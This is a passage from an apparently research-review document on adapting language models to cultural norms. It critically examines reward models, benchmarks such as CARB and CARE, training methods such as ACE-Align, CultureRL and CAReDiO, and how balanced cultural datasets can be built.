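General reward models may score a polite, fluent answer highly even when it goes against a cultural norm. In a German example, a colleague receives a farewell gift at work, and the norm is to open it straight away. General reward models gave a higher score to an answer that recommended thanking everyone warmly and opening it later in private. In a controlled test with 71 scenarios, general reward models were fairly good at telling an appropriate answer from a vague one. They were much less reliable when the alternative was equally polite but recommended the opposite action. CRISP's reward model made this distinction more consistently.

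One reason may be that general reward models are usually trained on people's choices between two answers. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (October 2026) examined why people preferred one answer in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Agreement with the person's own values came up in 11.4% of the explanations, while helpfulness came up in 55.7%. Even when the two answers differed most in values, the share mentioning such agreement was 10.4%. A reward model trained on such choices learns mostly about the general quality of answers.

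### Testing the reward models themselves

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces *CARB*, a benchmark to help developers decide which reward model to trust before spending money on training. It covers ten cultures, identified by language: Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Vietnamese. The questions cover everyday cultural knowledge, values (from the WVS), safety, and language (mainly idioms). In each of 8,576 items, the reward model must pick the right answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Strong models wrote the right answers using reference material on the culture in question, while the wrong answers came from models given material that didn't match. The test therefore measures mainly whether a reward model can tell one culture from another.

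Qwen3-235B came first with 76.5%, followed by GPT-4.1 with 75.9% and two DeepSeek models. Seven of the top ten were ordinary language models prompted to compare answers. The best model built to return only a score, a Skywork model with 27 billion parameters, came fifth with 73.0%. Safety was the easiest domain and values the hardest. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date, but it includes several graders that researchers still use.

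To find out what affects the graders' scores, Zhang and colleagues edited answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures. In one version they replaced the central cultural content but kept the culture's name. In each of the others they kept the content but removed the name, changed the language or rephrased the sentences. A good grader's score should change a lot in the first case and little in the rest. Of the ten graders tested, only the best score-only model and the two best prompted models met this standard. The scores of the other seven depended more on surface features. The language test is slightly unfair, because a user who asks in Arabic has good reason to give a reply in Chinese a lower score. But if a grader's score depends more on the word "Chinese" than on the custom described, a model trained with it could learn to add country names to its answers.

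Reward models that rank higher on CARB produce better models on average. Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to train the same Llama-based model with each of 17 reward models. CARB scores explained over 60% of the variation in the trained models' results on three multilingual tests, while an older multilingual benchmark of general quality explained less than 10%. GPT-4o wrote or translated many of CARB's questions and also graded two of the three tests, which may make the link look stronger than it is.

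The CRISP experiments show that a reward model can rank well on one benchmark and still choose answers poorly on another. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model was the best score-only grader on CARB, but when it was used to pick the best of 16 answers on CultureForest, the result was slightly worse than random picks (56.0 against 56.9). An answer meant for another culture is apparently easier to recognise than a polite mistake within one culture.

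Zhang and colleagues also proposed a remedy, *Think-as-Locals*, in which the grader writes criteria for the culture before comparing two answers. Reinforcement learning rewards it for the correct verdict and for criteria that make the correct verdict more probable. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 62.6% to 78.8% on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB and beat the much larger Qwen3-235B. Most of that gain probably came from the training data, because a rival method reached 75.5% with a comparable set-up.

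### Which training method works best

Survey answers make it simpler to compare training methods, because the reward can be a formula instead of a grader's opinion. In *ACE-Align*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on Llama-3.1-8B with personas from 14 countries. They trained on the WVS and used a score of 100 × (1 − W), where W is the average normalised Wasserstein distance, so 100 is a perfect match. The table gives the average for personas with a country and one other attribute.

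| Method | What training encourages | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | | 81.25 |
| SFT on majority answers | The group's most common answer | 80.30 |
| PPO | An answer earns the share of people who gave it | 80.42 |
| DPO | The more common answer in each pair of options | 81.56 |
| GRPO | Answers the model gives less often than people do | 83.85 |
| SFT on answer shares (SimLLM) | The same shares as among people | 84.49 |
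| ACE-Align | The same differences between groups as among people | 85.87 |

PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is the older reinforcement learning method from which GRPO derives. Each algorithm in the table had a different target, so the results don't show which algorithm is better. In the earlier example, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of people choose options 1 to 4. The PPO reward favours the wrong behaviour here, because always answering 4 earns 0.40 on average, while answering in the same proportions as people earns only 0.30.

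The GRPO reward is the logarithm of people's share for an answer minus the logarithm of the model's share. If 40% of people answer 4 and the model does so in 80% of its samples, that answer earns ln(0.4 / 0.8) = −0.69. The reward is zero for every option only when the shares match. A later section covers whether this preserves the spread of opinion in practice. The two SFT methods also differ in their target, and the one trained on shares instead of majority answers scored 4.2 points higher. The choice of target thus seems to matter more than the choice between supervised and reinforcement learning.

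ACE-Align adds a different target. It takes two personas that differ in one attribute (sex, education, marital status, or urban or rural residence) and compares their answers. If 30% of urban and 50% of rural people choose option 1, the model's share for that option should also rise by 20 percentage points. The loss is the average gap between the model's shift and the human shift, calculated on cumulative shares:

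L = (1 / K) × Σₖ |ΔF_model(k) − ΔF_people(k)|

Here ΔF(k) is the change in the share of answers at option k or below, and K is the number of options. A model could match the change by going from 10% to 30% even if its starting level is wrong, so Luo and colleagues first train it for one pass on each group's majority answer to set a rough starting level. Training on the majority answers alone lowered the score by 0.95 and training on the shifts alone raised it by 1.43, but combining them raised it by 4.62.

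ACE-Align's lead over the next best methods, SimLLM and GRPO, is less certain because it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On Qwen3-8B, however, ACE-Align gained 4.6 points on average, while DPO, PPO and GRPO all scored below the untuned model. GRPO's gain of 2.60 on Llama is therefore not dependable.

Much of that gain also comes from three countries. Luo and colleagues tested on a held-out fifth of the WVS data for Egypt, Ethiopia and Nigeria, and on a different survey, the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), for the other 11 countries. With two attributes in the persona, GRPO gained 9.4 points in the three African countries and 0.4 in the rest. The African countries started with lower scores and so had more room to improve, but the choice of survey clearly matters too. In the other 11 countries, ACE-Align gained 9.0 points on the WVS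 and only 3.5 on the ISSP, so more than half of its improvement on the training survey did not carry over to another survey about similar subjects.

In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) got better results than SFT by using reinforcement learning with a language model as the judge. They chose 62 WVS questions whose most common answer differs between countries and turned each country's answer into a written norm. GPT-4o-mini scores a reply +1 if it supports at least one relevant norm, −1 if it contradicts any, and 0 if it is evasive or irrelevant. A single Qwen2.5-3B model tuned with GRPO for nine countries averaged 82.8 on a measure of similarity to WVS answers, against 79.5 for SFT. On identifying offensive and hateful texts, it averaged 48.2, against 42.1 for SFT and 41.2 for the untuned model. Separate models for each country did worse on the WVS measure (79.5) and about as well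 on the texts (48.3), which slightly supports joint tuning.

The gain on offensive texts is the more convincing one because the norms came from the World Values Survey. But this reward has the same weakness as the PPO reward in the previous comparison. A reply that sides with a large minority gets −1, the same as a reply that nobody in the country would agree with.

### Rewarding a whole conversation

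All of these rewards grade one answer at a time. In a real conversation, a user may mention a religious restriction early and ask for a restaurant ten messages later. In *CulSTAR*, Zheng, Tan and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations of up to 20 turns, set in ten regions of East and Southeast Asia, and counted how often a model respected a cultural requirement when it applied.

The method gives the model a written memory of what it has learned about the user. It also splits each turn into three stages (answering, checking the answer and revising it) and rewards each separately. Fixed rules grade whatever has a known right answer, such as whether the model updated its memory correctly, and a language model judge scores the rest. Using fixed rules for part of the reward limits how much the model can gain by exploiting the judge.

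In English, Llama-3.1-8B respected 58.4% of applicable requirements before training and 75.3% afterwards. In local languages, the share rose from 50.5% to 76.9%. Most of the improvement came from the memory and a short round of supervised training. The stage rewards mainly reduced outright contradictions in English, from 11.2% to 7.2%. GRPO that rewarded only the final answer respected slightly more of the requirements in English but contradicted them 11.1% of the time. Despite its multilingual training, CulFiT did worse than the untuned model on all seven measures of consistency in local languages. High scores on single answers are therefore weak evidence about long conversations, although these results, too, came from simulated users and a language-model judge (GPT-5.5).

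### Who decides what is appropriate

In CRISP, language models wrote the scenarios and graded both the training answers and the test. People contributed mainly through the norms in the older benchmarks, though a model had extracted some of those norms from multiple-choice questions. Two annotators also graded 100 answers. Their agreement with GPT-5.6 Sol (0.73, where 1 is perfect) was about as high as their agreement with each other (0.70).

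This is good evidence that the model can tell whether an answer follows a given norm. But the annotators, like GPT-5.6 Sol, could see the norm, so their agreement can't show whether it is right or how much Germans would mind if a colleague took a gift home unopened. Yuan and colleagues describe their norms as "contextual references rather than universal prescriptions", but a reward model turns each one into a preference that applies every time.

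In CulFiT, the standard for a culturally appropriate answer comes from collected statements and a model's summaries of them. One critique lists the custom of boiling eggs in urine among the omissions in an answer about eggs in China. CultureRL uses the majority survey answer as the standard, but only for questions that GPT-4o classified as closely tied to culture.

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* casts doubt on whether models or surveys can replace people in judging which answers are culturally appropriate. Its dataset, Re³Culture, contains judgments from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They chose situations they considered realistic and culturally important, ranked the values at stake and wrote an answer. Their answers to a general values questionnaire predicted which of two values they would put first in a concrete situation only 53% of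 the time, compared with 50% by chance. A reward based on survey answers may therefore poorly reflect what people would want in a particular case.

Participants answered twice, once with their own views and once with what they believed their community expects, and the two sets of answers differed. In nearly every culture tested, language models told to answer as members of that culture came closer to the perceived expectations than to people's own views. The models' answers were also closer to those of adults under 45 than to those of older adults. If a model acting as judge has the same leanings, it will favor answers that match a culture's perceived expectations over answers that match what its members think.

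Even a perfect judge would need a rule for cases where people in the same culture disagree. On one values questionnaire, demographic groups within a culture differed almost as much as the cultures did (0.31 against 0.35). CRISP and CultureRL both reduce this variation to a single verdict per answer. The reward would be more informative if many people in each culture graded the same answers without seeing the norm, and if the data included the spread of their grades.

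## Survey answers, narratives and generated conversations as training data

Much cultural fine-tuning trains a model on example texts, without using rewards. CultureLLM and CultureSPA based their texts on survey questions. Three later projects instead used encyclopedia articles, short scenes from everyday life, and text that language models wrote.

### One custom in three kinds of text

In Velmar, an invented country, some people bring a bag of salt when they first visit a friend's new home. The host puts it on the table without saying thank you.

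| Kind of text | How the custom might appear |
|---|---|
| Survey answer | How important is tradition to you? Answer: 2, on a scale from 1 to 4 |
| Encyclopedia article | Guests in Velmar traditionally bring salt to a new home. The custom dates from an old salt tax and is most common in the north. |
| Everyday scene | Mira brings salt to a colleague's new flat. He puts it on the table without thanking her, and they sit down to eat. Was he rude? No. |

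The survey answer shows how much people value tradition but doesn't mention salt. The article describes the custom and where it is common, but a model would still have to work out how a guest or host should behave. The scene makes the right behaviour clear, but it also suggests that everybody in Velmar follows the rule. A generated conversation is a longer scene, in which the salt may go unexplained.

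### Adding articles and scenes to survey answers

In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the three kinds of text in the table. They trained a separate LoRA adapter for each of ten cultures, defined by language. The survey data were WVS answers augmented using CultureLLM's rewording method. The encyclopedia text was one Wikipedia article per culture, and the scenes came from NormAd, a collection of social norms with short stories about them. The amounts were small and uneven, ranging from 76 Wikipedia sentences for Spanish to 434 for English, and from 27 NormAd examples for Korean to 239 for Arabic.

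They tested every adapter on the offensive-text collections of all ten cultures. If adapters learn something specific, the Korean one should do best on Korean texts. Their *distinctiveness score* measures this. If M(i, j) is the F1 score of culture i's adapter on culture j's texts, then for n cultures

D = (1 / n) × Σᵢ M(i, i) / maxⱼ M(j, i)

A score of 1 means that no other adapter performs better on a culture's texts than that culture's own adapter. The next table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, in that order. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in subjects such as biology and mathematics.

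| Training data | Distinctiveness | F1 on offensive texts | F1 on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | | 30.0 / 40.4 / 49.1 | 45.4 for Llama |
| Survey | 0.76 / 0.81 / 0.92 | 29.6 / 39.2 / 48.1 | 42.8 / 45.3 / 68.3 |
| Wikipedia | 0.81 / 0.83 / 0.89 | 35.4 / 36.7 / 44.2 | 26.3 / 8.2 / 58.3 |
| NormAd | 0.85 / 0.79 / 0.91 | 38.4 / 37.1 / 48.3 | 19.6 / 8.1 / 65.6 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 / 0.80 / 0.90 | 31.2 / 37.3 / 46.0 | 49.0 / 47.1 / 68.2 |
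| Survey and NormAd | 0.89 / 0.83 / 0.94 | 40.9 / 40.0 / 47.7 | 50.4 / 55.2 / 67.5 |
| All three | 0.76 / 0.73 / 0.86 | 38.2 / 37.9 / 44.1 | 52.6 / 64.9 / 67.3 |

Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that training on survey answers alone makes cultures look alike and that adding narratives keeps them distinct. The clearest case of cultures looking alike is Llama's Spanish adapter, which was trained only on survey answers and was the best of the ten adapters on eight of the ten cultures' texts, including the Arabic and Bengali ones. Only the mixture of survey answers and NormAd consistently improved distinctiveness, although they report this improvement for narratives in general. Adding Wikipedia to the survey answers lowered the score for Gemma and Qwen, and the mixture of all three did no better than survey answers alone in any model.

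The score has a serious flaw. Ten identical adapters would get a perfect 1, because none would beat any other. The score can therefore rise when adapters become more alike, and the detailed results for Llama suggest that this was part of what happened. With survey answers only, a culture's own adapter averaged 76% of the best adapter's F1 on that culture's texts, and the other nine averaged 72%. With NormAd added, the figures were about 88% and 80%. The own adapter's lead doubled from 4 to 8 points, so the adapters did become somewhat more distinctive. But most of the rise came from a general improvement, and the number of cultures whose own adapter performed best fell from two to one (Spanish).

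That general improvement may come partly from the form of the NormAd stories. Each ends with a question about whether someone's behavior was socially acceptable, which is similar to asking whether a text is offensive. However, only Llama benefited. Gemma and Qwen did slightly worse on offensive texts with every mixture than with no training.

The evidence that survey training interferes with factual knowledge is also weak. Llama lost 2.6 points on MMLU after training on survey answers. The much larger losses after training on NormAd alone were mostly due to answer format, since 72% of Llama's answers and 83% of Gemma's were unusable. The gains are equally hard to interpret as changes in knowledge. Llama's score rose to 50.4 when stories about etiquette were added to the survey answers, but those stories are unlikely to have taught it subjects such as biology.

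Some adapters were also trained on survey answers from one place and a Wikipedia article about another. The "Spanish" adapter combined answers from Mexico and Argentina with an article on the culture of Spain, the "Portuguese" one combined Brazilian answers with an article on Portugal, and the "English" one combined American answers with an article on England. This may be one reason why Wikipedia helped so little.

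### Learning from staged conversations

Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025), in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, left survey answers out of the training data. Their five-step method, CLCA, draws on theories that people acquire culture by imitating others, receiving instruction and understanding what others intend.

1. GPT-4 adapts existing social scenes to a country by changing the names, occupations and settings. A bar in London, for instance, becomes a teahouse in Suzhou. It also writes new scenes based on collections of social norms. Each scene has two characters with private goals.
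2. Two copies of Llama-3.1-70B play the characters. Their prompts include a few labels for the national culture, based on Hofstede's scores and the Inglehart–Welzel map. China's labels include "highly hierarchical" and "highly restrained".
3. GPT-4 rates the quality and cultural fit of each conversation, then criticises its own ratings. The researchers discard conversations that it confidently judges to be bad.
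4. A model states the intention behind each turn in a short sentence, and adds the cultural expectation behind it if it is very certain of one.
5. A smaller model trains on two tasks with LoRA. One is to take part in the conversation, once as each character, and the other is to state the intentions.

Filtering left between 69 (Japan) and 143 (Britain) conversations per country. In the test, each model answered 44 WVS questions on social values and norms as 1,000 personas from each of five countries: Britain, China, Germany, Japan and Mexico. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the personas' answers from real respondents' answers, where 0 is a perfect match, and the share of personas' answers that exactly matched those of the respondents.

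| Model | Divergence before → after | Exact matches before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.601 → 0.511 | 31.6% → 39.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.632 → 0.608 | 29.8% → 31.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.608 → 0.593 | 32.8% → 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.482 → 0.488 | 44.1% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.596 → 0.552 | 32.1% → 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.575 → 0.532 | 32.7% → 37.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.608 → 0.603 | 32.7% → 33.7% |

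Training with CLCA moved six of the seven models closer to people's survey answers, although three barely changed. Qwen2.5-7B got slightly worse, but before training it was closer to those answers than any of the models were after training. Switching from Llama-3.1-8B to untuned Qwen would have improved the match more than training Llama with CLCA.

The most useful evidence on types of text comes from further experiments with Llama-3.1-8B. Training on conversations about maths problems reduced the divergence by up to 0.02. Conversations about Wikipedia articles on the five cultures made no difference, and role-played chats about dishes, dances and festivals increased it by 0.01. The social conversations alone reduced it by 0.03 and the stated intentions alone had no effect, but the two together reduced it by 0.09. It isn't clear why the intentions help only in combination.

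Both studies found that encyclopedic text adds little and that social situations add more, at least for some models. That is plausible, since what people eat at a festival is weak evidence of their views on working mothers. But Liu and colleagues did not report a test of a model trained on another country's conversations, so it's hard to tell how much Llama learned about Mexico in particular and how much about social situations in general. The test they did report was also not fully independent of the training data, because the Inglehart–Welzel map is calculated from WVS answers and its labels were in the role-players' prompts.

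Those labels are also an obvious source of stereotypes, and the stated intentions can reinforce them. In a sample conversation, a Chinese security guard offers to walk a tourist to the restroom. In the model's explanation, he is showing the respect customary in Chinese culture, especially towards an older person. The tourist is 45 and the guard 35, and a helpful guard anywhere might make the same offer.

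Liu and colleagues acknowledge the risk of caricature and had people from each country check five conversations. The checkers accepted 79% of the intentions that referred to culture, with rates from 61% for Germany to 92% for Japan. They sometimes disagreed completely, with one calling an example excellent and another calling it impossible for the culture. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026) uses similar role-play to test whether a model can pick up unstated norms during a conversation, instead of training it on them beforehand.

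### Choosing what is typical and distinctive

CAReDiO, by Yao and colleagues, instead addresses how to choose the most useful examples when a model can generate any number of them. It looks for examples that are *representative*, meaning they capture something central and widely shared in the culture, and *distinctive*, meaning they are not equally true of other cultures. "Family matters" is representative of China but hardly distinctive, while a village festival may be distinctive but too obscure to be representative.

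To measure representativeness, they have a model estimate how much an answer y to a question x points to the culture c:

Δ = ln p(c | x, y) − ln p(c | x)

p(c | x) is the probability of the culture given only the question, and p(c | x, y) is the probability given both the question and the answer. If the answer raises the probability from 10% to 60%, Δ is ln 6, or about 1.8. One model makes this judgment in more than 20 roles, including 15 ordinary people with different backgrounds, a few experts on the culture, and three foreign researchers. The score is the average. The idea comes from a theory in anthropology that treats the beliefs shared by a culture's knowledgeable members as the best guide to that culture.

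To measure distinctiveness, the model also answers the question for the target culture and for the other cultures. A program turns all the answers into numerical representations and estimates the probability φ that y does not belong to any of the other cultures. The probability is high if y resembles the target culture's answer more than the others. The distinctiveness score Γ rises with φ once φ exceeds a threshold. This classification matched native speakers' judgments 91% to 95% of the time in a check of 800 examples from four countries.

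The total score is

S = λ₁Δ + λ₂Γ + λ₃N

N is the average difference in meaning from the other examples in the set, which discourages repetition, and the λs are weights. The method raises S by rewriting text, without training any model. The model first reads answers from other countries, then writes several answers to a question in different roles, and the program keeps the highest-scoring one. The model then rewrites the question to draw out more answers like the high-scoring ones. These two steps repeat, but most of the gain comes in the first round. Finally, the researchers remove near-duplicates from the highest-scoring examples and use the rest for supervised fine-tuning.

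On 15 cultures, CAReDiO beat the one-line role-play prompt by an average of 3.7 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 3.1 for Qwen2.5-7B, 1.4 for Gemma-3-27B and 1.0 for GPT-4.1. The method also needs little data. Qwen reached its best level in open conversation with only 100 examples per culture. The other results kept improving up to 2,000, but the first few hundred examples helped most.

Representativeness and distinctiveness both seem to matter as selection criteria. In an experiment with Qwen, the role-play prompt averaged 58.1. Selecting only for representativeness gave 59.4, selecting only for distinctiveness gave 58.5, and using both gave 61.8.

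### How the selection can produce a stereotype

A stereotype often starts with a real difference. Something is more common in one group than elsewhere, and people come to treat it as true of the whole group. CAReDiO's formula for representativeness can make the same mistake. By Bayes' rule, which the paper uses in its own derivation, Δ can also be written as

Δ = ln p(y | x, c) − ln p(y | x)

This formula compares how common an answer is in the culture with how common it is overall. Suppose 30% of people in Velmar bring salt to a new home, against 2% worldwide, and 90% bring something to eat or drink, against 80% worldwide. Salt scores ln 15, or 2.7, while food and drink score only 0.12, even though 70% of people in Velmar don't bring salt. The formula largely measures how distinctive an answer is, although it was meant to measure how typical it is. The second criterion then rewards distinctiveness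 again.

The published prompts reduce this problem somewhat by instructing each role to rate from 1 to 5 how representative a point is and by warning against niche or extreme views. Salt would therefore probably score lower in practice than the formula implies. However, the prompt for writing answers asks for points that are "distinctive and unique" to the culture.

Yao and colleagues' first piece of evidence against the worry is the agreement among the roles. When GPT-5 played seven roles, their consensus matched the most common answer in international opinion surveys 59.9% of the time, against 58.6% for single roles. This suggests that averaging removes some individual errors. But all the roles come from one model, so they are likely to share its stereotypes, and consensus doesn't filter out a stereotype they all share.

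A better argument is that the tuned models also did well on questions written by people. On the harder version of CulturalBench, Qwen scored 40.2% with CAReDiO, 36.7% with the role-play prompt and 38.9% with no prompt. Data full of false claims would probably have lowered that score. However, a question with one correct answer can't show whether a model applies a true generalisation to too many people.

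The most relevant test compares China, Japan and South Korea, three cultures that a model might easily confuse. Models trained on CulturePark's data matched their own country's most common survey answers 2.4 points more often than those of the other two countries. With CAReDiO, this gap grew to 5.3 points. Accuracy for the home country rose by 1.2 points on average, so the wider gap partly reflects a better match to that country's answers. But more than half of the growth came from lower accuracy for the neighbouring countries, which could also happen if a model exaggerated real differences.

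Native speakers from China, Japan, Poland and the United States preferred the tuned models' answers to the alternatives', and rated CAReDiO's training data above older datasets for accuracy and importance. The rating scale weakens this evidence because it favors answers that are specific to a culture. It gives a culturally neutral answer 2 points out of 5 and reserves the top marks for answers that express the culture's values in detail, so a sensible answer that would suit people anywhere gets a low mark.

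The automatic ratings of conversations show a similar pattern. Untuned GPT-5 scored 2.2 out of 5 without the role-play prompt and 4.5 with it. The prompt is unlikely to have made GPT-5's advice twice as good, but it would make the answers more obviously tied to a particular country. About two thirds of Qwen's average gain over the role-play prompt came from these conversation ratings.

The published examples show what such ratings can encourage. The South Korean model's answer to a request for help with a difficult boss includes an explanation of *jeong*, an emotional bond, and a recommendation for "ddeokbokki nights", named after a spicy rice cake dish. The British model's answer to a person who has struggled with honesty since childhood covers British humour and the concept of "keeping it British", while the untuned model's answer suggested seeing a therapist and starting with small steps.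 Some Koreans and Britons might like the tuned answers, but others would surely find them irrelevant.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that by emphasizing representativeness they may overlook rare or emerging practices. They did not test for stereotypes directly or measure whether the tuned models still reflect disagreement within a country. A simple first check would be to ask native speakers what share of people in their country a statement applies to, instead of how well it expresses the culture. For the salt in Velmar, the right answer would be about three in ten, and the training text could then include that figure.

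## Native speakers' judgments and the meaning of a balanced dataset

Most of the training data described so far came from old surveys or from language models. For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) instead had native speakers of Arabic, Chinese and Japanese judge thousands of answers to questions about culture. Models trained on these judgments improved, but by very different amounts. These uneven gains raise the question of how much data each population should get, and researchers can mean different things when they call a dataset "balanced".

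### What the judges did

CARE contains 3,490 questions and about 31,700 answers. The questions cover cultural entities (such as particular dishes), opinions about those entities, social norms, everyday common sense, and "literacy" (language, proverbs and slang). One question, in Chinese, is whether it is bad to give someone a red envelope containing 40 yuan. It may be, because the word for "four" sounds like the word for "death". Another is about a Lebanese saying, that someone's face doesn't smile to hot bread. Llama-3.1-8B's answer was that the saying is about people who live simply and smile, but it describes someone who always frowns.

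Most of the questions came from Aya, a multilingual collection that native speakers wrote. Guo and colleagues removed the general ones (such as how many hearts an octopus has), which left 1,324 in Chinese, 600 in Japanese and only 457 in Arabic. They added questions from smaller collections but still had few on norms and common sense. Native speakers studying abroad therefore searched social media for posts about culture shock and then wrote 646 more questions.

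Nine language models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-4o, answered every question. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators then ranked the answers and rated them from 1 to 10 for how culturally appropriate they were. The highest-rated and lowest-rated answers to each question form a preference pair for DPO, which trains the model to prefer the first to the second. The other seven answers go unused. Two other preference methods, KTO and SimPO, worked about equally well.

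The test used another 150 questions per culture. GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a human reference answer, and its grades correlated strongly (0.93) with those of native annotators. The table gives the average grades before and after training.

| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
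| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Guo and colleagues also trained models on translations of two general preference datasets, which focus on truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. CARE worked better, and they report that it is a third to a seventeenth the size of the general data. This is true for Arabic (644 training questions against about 2,000) and Japanese (757 against 12,900), but the Chinese datasets were similar in size (1,513 against 1,700 to 2,000). The general data were also synthetic and translated from English, so CARE's advantage may come partly from native writing and human judgment, not only from its cultural content.

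### Whether strong models gain most

Guo and colleagues conclude that models with stronger cultural performance at the start benefit more from the training. Their figures only partly support this. Mistral, the weakest model overall, barely improved, which fits the claim. But Llama, the second weakest, gained the most in all three languages. It improved in 14 of the 15 combinations of language and question category, as many as Gemma and one more than Qwen. Perhaps a model needs some minimum knowledge before the judgments can help, but two weak models are too few to establish that.

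The comparison between cultures fits the claim slightly better. The four models started best on Chinese questions and worst on Japanese ones. They gained 0.48 points on average in Chinese, 0.45 in Arabic and 0.22 in Japanese, and the gap between Chinese and Japanese grew for every model. Since the Chinese training set was twice as large as the Japanese one, the cause could be the amount of data, the models' prior knowledge or both.

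Either explanation is bad news for populations that models already serve poorly. Less material exists about them, and preference pairs are a poor way to supply missing knowledge, such as the meaning of a proverb the model has hardly ever seen. Llama's and Qwen's scores on Japanese language and proverbs fell. However, adding questions about foreign cultures to the training data raised scores on the local culture, from 4.69 to 4.87 in Chinese and from 2.98 to 3.50 in Arabic. A small culture may therefore benefit from data about other cultures.

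*The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) measured how much cultural material is in the data used at each stage of training, with a language model labelling 5.6 million texts. About 65% of the sampled web text had cultural content, compared with 12% of a popular dataset for supervised fine-tuning, 18% of a preference dataset and under 1% of a dataset for training reasoning. Fine-tuning a finished 3-billion-parameter model on only the cultural part of such data raised its accuracy on social norms by 0.2 points and lowered its mathematics score by 5.0 points.

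Keeping all the data and labelling it worked better. Training with labels for culture, place, subject, task and language gave 8.0 points higher accuracy on norms than training on the same data without labels, but 1.0 point lower accuracy on everyday cultural knowledge. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the cultural labels.

### Four meanings of balance

A dataset can have the same number of examples for every country, a number proportional to each country's population, or the same number for every topic. It can also have enough judgments from each country to show how people there disagree. As an illustration, suppose three invented countries have 100 million, 18 million and 2 million people, and the budget is 9,000 examples, each of which is one person's judgment on one question.

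The topic rule doesn't mention countries, so each country's share of the dataset depends on what material exists. Suppose there are three topics with 3,000 examples each. The large country supplies 80% of the available material on food, 70% on family and 60% on religion. The medium country supplies 15%, 20% and 30%, and the small country supplies 5%, 10% and 10%.

For the last rule, suppose a typical question divides people 90 to 10 in the large country, 50 to 50 in the medium one and 80 to 20 in the small one. If a share p of people hold a view, an estimate of p from n randomly chosen people has a standard error of

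√(p(1 − p) / n)

For this error to be the same in all three countries, n must be proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.09, 0.25 and 0.16. The countries then get 18%, 50% and 32% of the examples.

| Rule | Large country | Medium country | Small country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers per country | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| In proportion to population | 7,500 | 1,350 | 150 |
| Equal numbers per topic | 6,300 | 1,950 | 750 |
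| Coverage of disagreement | 1,620 | 4,500 | 2,880 |

The small country does best when each country has the same number of examples. Each of its examples then stands for 667 people, compared with about 33,000 for the large country. If examples are allocated in proportion to population, the small country gets very few. With 100 questions, 150 examples give only one or two judgments per question, too few to show any disagreement. The topic rule looks neutral but favours whichever country already has the most written about it.

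Allocating the budget to cover disagreement gives half of it to the medium country, because its people are the most divided. The large country loses the most, which matters for the 10% of its people who disagree with the majority. They number 10 million, five times the population of the small country, but would supply only about 162 judgments, compared with 750 under the population rule.

The right balance depends on how the data will be used. If one model serves users who are distributed like the population, sampling in proportion to population makes some sense. If each country gets its own model, population is nearly irrelevant, because a sample's precision depends on how many people answer and hardly at all on how many live in the country. The best aim then seems to be covering disagreement, but nobody knows how divided people are before asking them. A project could start with equal numbers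 from each country and spend the rest of its budget where the first answers differ most.

Existing datasets follow different rules for balance, and these rules are sometimes unstated. *Aligned but Flattened* uses between 1,410 and 1,860 training examples for each of 14 countries, and one version leaves out the United States and Australia as a test. CARE's test set has 30 questions per category for each culture, but its training set mostly reflects what data was available.

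Equal numbers per language would not mean equal numbers per country either. In the web text that Sahu and colleagues examined, 74% of the Portuguese cultural samples with a known location concerned Brazil and 11% Portugal. Adding languages increased the number of places covered but eventually stopped increasing the share of cultural content. Only one of the 50 most common locations in the text was African.

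*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, is the closest large example of covering disagreement. It collected 233,319 comparisons of answers, made by people in Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States and balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, so the data can show how opinion was divided as well as which answer people preferred.

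They also found, in a survey of 15,000 people in the same countries, that preferences varied widely within each country, while 21 language models nearly always gave secular and individualistic answers in English. When a model wrote four answers independently, only 15% of the sets on average included one that expressed traditional values. Asking it to write four answers with diverse values together raised this to 60%. If none of the answers reflects what a person wants, their rating can't reveal it, and adding more judges doesn't help. CARE may have this weakness, because its answers came from nine models that weren't asked for diverse values.

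### Adjusting one reward model to seven countries

Most developers have to work with whatever data they can get. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) proposes SCPO, a method for making better use of small and uneven national datasets. The researchers fine-tune a separate version of one general reward model for each of seven countries: Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. The data come from PRISM, a collection of conversations, often on controversial subjects, in which people scored models' answers.

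The general reward model also helps to select the data. Let r₊ be its score for the answer that a person preferred and r₋ its score for the other. As in CRISP, the probability it assigns to the person's choice is p = σ(r₊ − r₋). The method has two steps:

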